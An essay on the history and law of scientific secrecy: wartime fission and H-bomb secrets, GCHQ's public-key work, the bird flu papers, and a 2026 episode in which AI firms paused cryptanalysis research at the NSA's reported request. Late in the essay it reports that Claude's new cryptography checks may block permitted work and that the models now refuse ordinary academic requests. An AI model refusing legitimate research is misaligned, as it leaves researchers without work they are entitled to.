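In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that a wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind about whether secure communication requires a shared secret. The report described a telephone system in which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper can't subtract the noise without knowing what the listener added. The two speakers need no shared secret because the listener helps hide the message.

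Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could do the same, and within a few minutes he proved that it could in theory. He wrote an internal report in January 1970, but he didn't know enough number theory to turn the proof into a practical cipher. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, a special case of RSA in which the published exponent equals the published number *n*. Malcolm Williamson later found what is now called Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

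Diffie and Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that July that the two Americans had little idea how to make it work. Diffie and Hellman worked out a method a month later. On October 15 an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, concluded in a memorandum that the technique was "no longer" a secret.

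GCHQ took almost four years to get from the general idea to a working cipher. Researchers working in the open took about ten months, from Diffie and Hellman's paper in June 1976 to the RSA report of April 1977. One comparison can't prove much, and GCHQ may have been slower only because Cocks heard about the problem late. But the difference is what we would expect if publication brings a problem to more people who might solve it.

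Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British also missed the best uses of their discovery, because military users didn't have the problems businesses had. He is probably right about digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message, since Ellis's history doesn't mention them. But he seems wrong that the British didn't see the technique as a way to solve the problem of managing keys, since Ellis describes that problem as his starting point.

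Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, warned in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as others discovered what only it had known. Bomgardner concludes that "the cryptologic world did not end" and that the agency kept doing its job. An official historian might be expected to reach that conclusion, but Inman later came to a similar view.

GCHQ kept its own work on public-key cryptography secret until December 1997, a month after Ellis died, but word of it had been leaking for years. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub and asked him how he had invented the technique, and Ellis answered, "That is what you did."

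### When silence gives the secret away

In 1940, the Soviet physicists G. N. Flyorov (often spelled Flerov) and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, but no American responded. This gave Flyorov a personal reason to notice the missing papers from which he inferred the American uranium project in 1942. According to a second-hand quotation on the website of JF Ptak Science Books, a colleague of the project's scientific leader later said that the lack of response helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were working on a bomb.

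Flyorov's letter to Stalin often gets too much credit for starting the Soviet bomb programme. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a secret British report that found a bomb feasible. Spies had also reported on German research. Stalin approved new uranium research in September 1942, but made it a top priority only after Hiroshima.

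The missing papers showed that there was a secret, and spies then supplied much of its content. By June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the Americans first tested one. Soviet scientists could not be sure Fuchs was reliable, so they checked everything themselves.

The hydrogen bomb was harder to steal, because when Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946 the Americans did not yet know how to build one. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the workable idea in spring 1951. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* summarises Russian archival research showing that Soviet physicists found it early in 1954. Until then they had also been working on an unworkable design like Teller's earlier one.

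In 1952 Hans Bethe told the Atomic Energy Commission that every important point of the early American programme had been wrong, and predicted that anyone relying on Fuchs's information would fail in the same way. Teller feared that Fuchs had passed on a crucial principle. Both men were partly right, because Fuchs had passed the principle on but nobody on either side yet understood its importance.

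### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began an experiment to see how far a country could get toward building a nuclear bomb without spies. Analysts at the time called whichever state might build the bomb next the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has compiled the publicly available information on the experiment.

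Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics, to design a militarily useful atomic bomb. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only unclassified publications. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing, so that no one could give them a hint by looking surprised. They received security clearances anyway, because whatever they designed would be born secret.

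The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took three. In April 1967 the physicists were ready for a hypothetical test of their design. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, eventually told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memorandum inviting colleagues to hear the results, Fulton (1967) wrote that the results had fairly serious implications for arms control.

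The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep a capable country from designing a basic atomic bomb, but it did not include building one. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use Livermore's computers. They found some possible security leaks in the laboratory and in the open literature, so they may have drawn on information that the rules excluded.

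The physicists already knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known when they started. No secrecy rule could remove this advantage.

The Department of Energy still withholds most of the final report, including the list of public books and articles that the physicists used. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that a compilation of public information can itself be secret. That argument is more convincing here, even though classifying a reading list sounds absurd, because experts at a weapons laboratory had checked the physicists' result.

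### The bird flu papers

Biology has no equivalent of the born-secret rule, so American officials had to rely on persuasion when a dangerous result appeared in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

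In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, asked the authors and journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The request was not binding, but the journals delayed the papers. They wanted the government to find a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them. Officials struggled to do so, partly because export rules and freedom-of-information law made it hard to share the details only with selected foreigners.

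The board changed its mind in March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing more about how the findings could help laboratories watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

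The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court upheld it, reading the European exemption for basic scientific research narrowly. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the manuscript had needed a licence.

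The effort delayed publication by only a few months. No misuse of the papers has since become public, though the benefits to disease surveillance are also hard to measure.

American policy now focuses on stopping such experiments before there is anything to publish. In July 2026 the government issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes the NIH's director calling it the first "explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give pathogens dangerous new abilities.

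*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, gives the fullest description of the policy. The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily, which would probably cover both ferret studies. An independent board will review doubtful projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for five years.

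Scientists have complained about the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Some of the 40 projects that officials had already suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. The ban covers only federally funded research, because Congress would have to pass a new law to control privately funded research.

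### How long the secrets lasted

The table shows the time from the discovery, or the start of the secrecy, until outsiders are first known to have had the information.

| Secret | Began | Known outside | Lasted about | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite's value in reactors, kept from Germany | 1940 | 1945 | 5 years | Official release at the end of the war |
| The existence of secret American fission research, kept from the Soviet Union | 1940 | 1942 | 2 years | Inference from missing papers |
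| Design of the first plutonium bomb, kept from the Soviet Union | 1945 | June 1945 | Months | Theft |
| The workable hydrogen bomb idea, kept from the Soviet Union | Spring 1951 | Early 1954 | 3 years | Independent discovery |
| The same idea, kept from the public | Spring 1951 | 1979 | 28 years | Private deduction, after a mistaken official release |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years | Independent discovery |
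| A practical public-key cipher | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years | Independent discovery |
| GCHQ's earlier discovery of both | 1970 | December 1997 | 28 years | Official release |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | Independent discovery |
| Methods in the bird flu papers | 2011 | May and June 2012 | Less than a year | Publication after the board changed its advice |

Independent discovery ended more of these secrets than theft did. The sample is biased, though, because a secret that has never come out can't appear in the table. Historians also write more about famous failures of secrecy than about its quiet successes.

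Still, rivals will probably find the same things. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter from a handbook for Energy Department classifiers, compares an active field of science to a ripening vine with pickers waiting in several countries. Within a few weeks in the spring of 1939, three groups in three countries estimated how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. By the end of 1940, six countries had groups studying the military use of uranium. Keeping one laboratory's result secret in these conditions might delay rivals by months rather than decades.

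Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer, perhaps because few people outside governments worked on ciphers in the 1970s. Those who did could study the finished standard but not the reasoning behind it. Even so, they had worked out several of IBM's design rules from the published tables before Coppersmith revealed them.

### Ideas, materials and skill

Frank told officials that after the war many people had imagined that the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit "on a few pieces of paper". He thought stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts, but that real understanding was much harder to pass on.

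In a 1995 article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons designers depend on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and from experienced colleagues, and can't fully write down. If they are right, a country that stole every document would still have to learn much of the craft for itself, and knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons could even disappear if everyone stopped making them.

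The Soviet atomic bomb supports part of this argument. Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, had Fuchs's detailed description in June 1945, but his team didn't test a bomb until August 1949. Their crash programme took about as long as the Manhattan Project had. But much of the delay came from a shortage of material rather than skill. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, purify graphite and build a reactor, which began producing plutonium only in June 1948. And because the war had devastated the country, the work might have taken longer without the stolen information.

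In the Nth Country Experiment, three newcomers designed a bomb without learning the craft from experienced designers, which is evidence against the strongest claims that design depends on tacit knowledge. But the report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus $10 million a year and several hundred workers to run it.

Materials and ideas are harder to separate in uranium enrichment, because a method of making bomb material is itself an idea. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. The designs saved Pakistan much research, but it still needed foreign suppliers and years of work to get the centrifuges running. Governments therefore have a better case for keeping enrichment methods secret than for hiding the basic principles of a bomb.

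The hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that hiding an idea can cause delay. By 1951 the Soviet Union had reactors, atomic bombs and excellent physicists, but it lacked the idea that Teller and Ulam had just found. It tested a bomb based on that idea in November 1955, three years after the first American test of one. The Americans had started thinking about such weapons earlier, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it.

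This suggests that secrecy about an idea most slows a rival that already has everything else it needs. Such rivals also have the scientists to rediscover the idea and the spies to steal it, so the delay tends to be short. A poor country or a terrorist group might never find the idea on its own, but it usually lacks the materials to use it anyway.

Secrecy may still be useful against weaker groups. Selden later said that a terrorist group with real technical skill and plenty of resources could certainly build a bomb. If such a group obtained stolen plutonium or enriched uranium, a public design would remove one of its remaining problems. The National Security Archive, which exists to get documents released, accepts that weapon designs deserve special protection.

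### What the secrecy cost

Secrecy slows the people who keep the secret as well as their rivals. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* lists duplicated research, weak peer review and difficulty recruiting good scientists, who often want to publish. It also reports a view that America's lead in microwave electronics and computing grew significantly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research in those fields.

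Mistakes also last longer when fewer people can look for them. Just before the First World War, according to the handbook, heavy secrecy led the British navy to choose the worse system for aiming its guns, and the navy suffered for this at the Battle of Jutland. Scientists who review secret work may lack the necessary expertise, and those with it may work on the project and want it to continue.

Secrecy can put people in immediate danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were handling material in ways that could have set off a chain reaction, because the Army had not told them what it was. Los Alamos had to press the Army to let him explain the risk. After the war, needless secrecy about radioactive fallout from weapons tests probably did much to destroy public trust in the Atomic Energy Commission.

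Secrecy also kept the public out of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers opposed developing it, and some of them thought nobody should ever build one. Their report stayed secret until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that a public debate might have delayed the weapon and made an international ban possible, and that Soviet scientists would have thought of it anyway. Holloway later presented evidence that stolen American information first got the Soviet Union interested in the weapon. This complicates DeVolpi's argument, but it also means secrecy had failed to keep the idea from Moscow.

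The financial cost of secrecy is easier to measure, though only roughly. The US government and its contractors spent about $5.2 billion protecting classified information in fiscal 2000. By one estimate, security accounts for up to half the cost of a classified development project.

Secrecy can be worth these drawbacks for a limited time. In 1945 a committee of scientists advising the Manhattan Project on what to release thought there were probably good reasons to keep tight control if war was likely within five or ten years. But it warned that such control could leave the country disastrously weaker about twenty years later.

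The Manhattan Project was secret, strictly compartmentalised and very successful. According to the handbook, this worked because the project employed most of the world's leading experts in the field, so the people best able to find its mistakes were already inside. A secret programme that lacks most of the experts can't be expected to do as well.

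## How has the US government restrained AI companies' research without a classification law?

In 2026 private researchers, this time at AI companies, again made discoveries in cryptography that worried the NSA. According to press reports, three companies stopped the work at the agency's request. No official has publicly named a law that required them to stop.

### What the companies and the government have confirmed

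Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, test their models' cryptographic ability before release. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement in which the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in "recent months" while testing unreleased models. Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when.

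The companies haven't said which ciphers are weak or exactly when they found out, and they are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public.

A mathematical weakness can be serious long before anyone can use it. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which some outsiders suspect is the problem, protects much of the internet's traffic. A user picks a secret number *k* and publishes the point obtained by adding *k* copies of a fixed point on a curve. Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the result quickly, but on a typical 256-bit curve the best published way of recovering *k* takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If an AI model found a method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, it would be 268 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Cautious users would start replacing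 the cipher anyway, because the next discovery might remove most of the remaining steps.

The government had gone public on December 2, three days before the companies did, when the NSA told everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, newer ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Late that night eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible.

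The warning revealed part of the secret. By the next day the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be fine for a while. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because the NSA had credited AI companies and hadn't mentioned any big advance in quantum computers. He may be wrong about the details, but foreign code-breakers now know there is something to find, and they can reason the same way, much as Flyorov did from the missing fission papers.

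### What anonymous sources add

In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause or any request from the NSA. Those details come from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks since the summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. The companies told the agencies that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause.

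Reuters published a fuller account the same day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two sources said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by the University of Michigan cryptographer Paul Grubbs, summarises other press reports. One of these, in the *Financial Times* of December 4, said that the NSA had also asked the companies to limit further work to small teams cooperating with the agency.

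These accounts mostly agree, although VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had paused. Several news organisations reported the request within a few days, so the NSA probably made it. However, they may have shared some sources, and the October date comes from only one.

The NSA responded on December 8 with a statement, quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was helping the companies defend themselves because foreign intelligence services were targeting "their models, research, and people". DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause. If the reports were simply false, the agency could easily have denied them. Officials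 who had asked three companies to stop one kind of research might honestly believe that they weren't slowing technology in general.

On the same day, Anthropic banned its customers from using Claude, its AI model, to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that keep it secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* that automatic checks enforce the ban on three of the company's models, even for security specialists in its Cyber Verification Program. Customers may still use Claude to add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption code.

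Anthropic expects the checks to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 sessions with its Opus model. The figure is low mostly because few people do cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes and ciphers. The checks could block a large share of those people's work. Anthropic also warned that the checks might stop some permitted work, such as designing new ciphers or doing related research in number theory.

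The company's stated reason for the ban was "the accelerating mathematical capabilities of advanced models", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic restricts Claude’s cryptography work as concerns mount over AI's rapid development* (2026). The company did not attribute the ban to the NSA, but the ban closely resembles one of the rules the agency was reportedly considering.

### The three proposals

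Reuters' sources described three possible rules, which the NSA had already shared with AI companies.

Under the first, people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. Agencies often require clearances of private employees who work on government projects, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Someone who receives a clearance normally has to sign a secrecy agreement. Signing would put a researcher who had previously promised the government nothing in much the same position as Frank Snepp, who lost in the Supreme Court because of his agreement with the CIA.

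The clearance rule would be hardest on foreigners, who generally can't get clearance. AI companies employ experts from all over the world, so they would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff. One source said that classification might even cut some non-American cryptographers off from their own results.

The NSA is also considering a requirement that companies give it a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking. Nobody has reported how long the agency could keep a finding to itself, or whether it could stop the company from publishing. Since the NSA also breaks foreign codes, it could exploit a weakness before anyone else could fix it.

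The last proposal would limit what commercial users can get AI models to do, as Anthropic has now done. Such a rule would bind the companies but affect everyone who uses their models, including academics who have never dealt with the NSA. Grubbs has heard from colleagues that the models now refuse requests for help with ordinary academic research that they would readily have granted a few weeks earlier.

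Reuters could not find out whether the NSA wants these to be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) calls the agency's request a directive, which goes further than Reuters' sources did, but also finds the legal authority unclear.

Ordinary classification would not cover a company's privately funded discovery unless the government owned or controlled it. The arrangement that the *Financial Times* reported could change this, because the government could classify the results if a small team at an AI company did its research for the NSA under a contract.

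The government could also use export controls, which cover some unpublished code-breaking technology and can stop a company from sharing it with its own foreign employees. The exemption for published research protects an academic who intends to publish, but probably not a company that has agreed to keep its methods secret.

### Compared with the voluntary review of the 1980s

From 1981 the NSA reviewed cryptography papers that authors chose to send it. The arrangements reported in 2026 differ in almost every respect.

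| | Voluntary review from 1981 | Requests and proposals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the terms | A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel | Officials and companies, in private talks |
| What the NSA asked for | Finished manuscripts | A pause in research; perhaps a first look at findings |
| Who takes part | Individual authors | At least three companies, and perhaps their customers |
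| Freedom to refuse | Explicit | Unclear; nobody has named a penalty |
| Time limit | The agency was supposed to reply promptly | No reported end to the pause |
| Appeal | An advisory committee of five | None reported |
| Security clearances | Only for the appeal committee | Perhaps for the researchers themselves |
| Control over research tools | None | Perhaps limits on what AI models will do |

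The change from reviewing papers to pausing research probably matters most. The NSA's reviewers objected to only a few of the papers they received. A pause stops harmless research too, and nobody can find out afterwards how much harmless research it prevented.

The NSA could reply that manuscripts often reached it too late, as it feared in the 1980s. That worry is more reasonable with a capable AI model, which might turn a vague idea into a working attack much faster than a professor could.

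Voluntary review of cryptography research faded as the field grew too large for it. AI has partly reversed that change. If only a few companies have models that can find cryptographic weaknesses, the NSA can reach most of the leading work with a few phone calls. Grubbs fears that the NSA could win the next fight over encryption "without firing a shot".

### Is the restraint worth its cost?

According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The fear is reasonable because the companies are responsible for their own security, and any agency with enough computers could use a stolen method immediately.

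Replacing weak ciphers also takes years. Earlier in 2026 President Trump moved the federal deadline for switching to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a target of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Most organisations are smaller and slower, and some equipment can't be updated.

The best argument for keeping the methods secret is that secrecy protects messages people have already sent. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so they can read it later. New ciphers can't protect a message that a foreign agency recorded last year. That message is safe only as long as the agency doesn't know the attack, and each year of secrecy gives some of those messages time to lose their value.

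In a podcast broadcast on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption a "special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. He said the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle who gets to see what. Two days later, according to Grubbs, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further and proposed that perhaps only the government and its national laboratories should have certain dangerous capabilities, such as code-breaking.

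Secrecy works only until rivals make the same discovery, and two companies had already found weaknesses separately within months. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The citation was odd because the companies had reportedly agreed to a pause, and it suggests that they disagreed with at least part of what the NSA wanted.

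Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause was probably less harmful than this comparison suggests, because Anthropic kept improving its models in general, and a Chinese company would still have to build one that could do the same mathematics. But if it built one within 90 days, the secret might not last much longer than that.

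Restraint can also make Americans less safe. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), an analysis for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that everyone who depends on encryption is more exposed if researchers can't look for flaws. One of its examples is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, with the government holding the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan.

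Castro also recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys. The scandal emerged in 2013 and led the government to withdraw the standard. The episode makes it harder to trust the agency as the only judge of which research is safe.

The replacements for today's ciphers need testing too. In the week of the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards the government wants everyone to adopt. The company found no practical way to break them, but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. It is much better to learn this before the whole world switches. Yet Anthropic's new rule also forbids customers from using Claude to look for attacks on the replacements.

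Grubbs thinks engineers will need AI models to work out which systems the recent discoveries affect and to design secure alternatives. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers won't get. He thinks some cryptographers may move to Europe and others may join AI companies and do research that is effectively secret. Grubbs's own work is at stake, which could influence his predictions, but Reuters' sources also described frustration among researchers at the companies.

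The case for withholding the details of a working attack for a year or two is fairly strong, and the companies were already doing that. Stopping the search for weaknesses is much harder to justify, because defenders also need to know what is weak, and other countries can keep looking.

### The June letter and the "voluntary" framework

A few months before the NSA's requests, the government showed that it could take an AI model off the market. In a letter of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. Lawfare, a website on national security law, discusses the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

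Such a letter can affect American customers too, because sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States can count as an export. A company that offers a model online can't easily check every user's nationality, and many of its own engineers are foreigners. If it suddenly needs a licence for all its foreign users and engineers, switching the model off for everyone may be the only safe way to comply.

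The department acted against products that a company was selling. Unlike the government in the *Progressive* case, it didn't have to show that anyone's ideas were secret. The exemption for published material would have been little help to Anthropic, which doesn't publish its most advanced models.

That month an executive order also called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and according to the Lawfare article, the result is a licensing system in practice.

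VandeHei's account supports this view. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". These may include the models that Anthropic withdrew in June, but his claim is hard to check because he doesn't name them. It is also hard to check because the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

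No report suggests that officials threatened to delay a model unless its maker stopped cryptography research. They may not have needed to, because a company that receives a request from the NSA knows that the same agency will examine its next model and that the Commerce Department can act within a day.

### Why companies comply

A company that objected might have a good case. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that these notices amounted to an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, even though the commission had no power to ban books. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not threaten private companies to suppress speech they dislike.

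Officials are still allowed to try to persuade companies, so a company would have to prove that the NSA went beyond persuasion. It would also have to convince a judge that a pause in research restricts speech. Running a model to search for a weakness is less like speech than publishing a paper about one.

Even a company that expected to win might not sue, because courts are slow and an AI model can be out of date within months. Philip Karn's lawsuit over a disk of encryption code lasted more than four years, and he never got a ruling on appeal. Courts have also held that Congress barred them from reviewing some export decisions, so a judge might never consider whether a licence requirement made sense.

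A lawsuit could also reveal the secret, because the company might have to describe its discovery to show that the pause harmed it. In the *Progressive* case, the government's affidavits confirmed that Howard Morland's article was essentially correct, and an AI company is unlikely to want to confirm its findings for a Chinese competitor. The government has the same reason to avoid court, which may be why it prefers asking companies to pause over ordering them to.

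Most importantly, these companies lose little money by complying. *The Progressive* existed to publish articles, and Carl Nicolai's group had invested much of its money in one scrambler. By contrast, an AI company earns very little from breaking codes, if Anthropic's figure of six sessions in 100,000 is representative. Delaying a new model by a month would cost it far more than abandoning cryptanalysis. Anthropic also had reason to avoid a quarrel in the autumn of 2026 because it first sold shares to the public that November.

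The companies may also agree with the NSA. Altman said he agreed about the government's authority, and nobody wants to be responsible for breaking the world's encryption. The NSA can offer help in return, including information about spies targeting the companies' staff. Lotz notes that some of the best-known people in the industry had called for slower AI development.

The academics who use the models have the most reason to object, but they have little chance in court. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it leaves Anthropic free to decide what customers may do with Claude. A cryptographer who sued the NSA would have to show that the agency caused the ban. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lost because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the users could not prove that the officials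 were the cause. Anthropic has also given its own reason for the ban, and the NSA has not said that it asked for anything.

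## Could the United States lawfully classify AI algorithms?

In 2026, the NSA reportedly asked three AI companies to pause their cryptography research, and they agreed, so the request didn't test whether the government could have forced them. Code-breaking is also an unusual case, because export rules have covered it for decades. Most of what AI companies discover is about how to build better models and has nothing to do with codes or weapons.

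Suppose a privately funded laboratory finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Officials fear that a hostile country would use the method to build dangerous models sooner. The laboratory has described the method in an internal memo and hasn't decided whether to publish it.

### What existing law reaches

The president's classification order would not cover a private AI algorithm, because it applies only to information the government owns or controls. A president could remove that requirement, since the order is not a statute, but this would achieve little. A president cannot create a crime, and the order's own sanctions don't apply to people with no ties to the government.

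The Atomic Energy Act is an even worse fit. Its category of Restricted Data covers information that "concerns" weapon design. If the training method qualified because a model trained this way could help someone design a bomb, calculus would qualify too. Officials would have a much better case if the laboratory had trained its model specifically to simulate nuclear explosions. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranks laws by their likely usefulness for overseeing AI and puts the Act in the second tier, alongside copyright and antitrust law.

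A secrecy order requires a patent application, which the laboratory never has to file. Even a company that files can publish before an order arrives. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, about three weeks after the company first applied for a patent on it. The defence agencies would have had six months to review the application.

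Export controls come closest to a power to classify AI algorithms. They cover unpublished "technology", which can include a training method. The Commerce Department's control list is little help to officials, though. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Biden-era rule would have created an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

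The department can get around such gaps by privately telling one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had often sent these letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about sales to China. The June letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have the company's Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees.

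The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that the law allowed this. The rule on sharing technology with foreigners in the United States applies only if someone "releases" it, and a chatbot user never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release. It also excludes object code from the rule, even though a patient programmer can work backwards from object code to source code. The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a chatbot's replies to a huge number of questions, a practice called distillation.

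An algorithm fits these rules much better than a chatbot, because a foreign engineer at the laboratory who reads the memo learns the technology itself. A letter forbidding the laboratory to show its method to foreigners without a licence would therefore avoid the main weakness of the letter Anthropic got. Officials would still need a legal basis for singling out the method. In June they cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, without explaining the connection, and a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. The statute seems more promising.

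But export controls would not stop the laboratory from sharing the algorithm with other Americans or publishing it under the exemption for published research, so they can keep an algorithm secret only as long as its owner wants it secret.

The department could abolish the exclusion for published AI research, as it has for some encryption software and gun files. It would then be licensing scientific publication, which Justice Department lawyers considered presumptively unconstitutional in 1981. The department also has older "catch-all" controls on helping foreign weapons programmes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks these controls already make it difficult to use American AI systems for that purpose. The controls would apply to a researcher who helped a foreign missile team, but hardly to one who posted a paper publicly.

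The remaining option is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Massey (2025) calls the president's powers over foreign access to AI models "sweeping" and counts export controls and the review of foreign investments among them.

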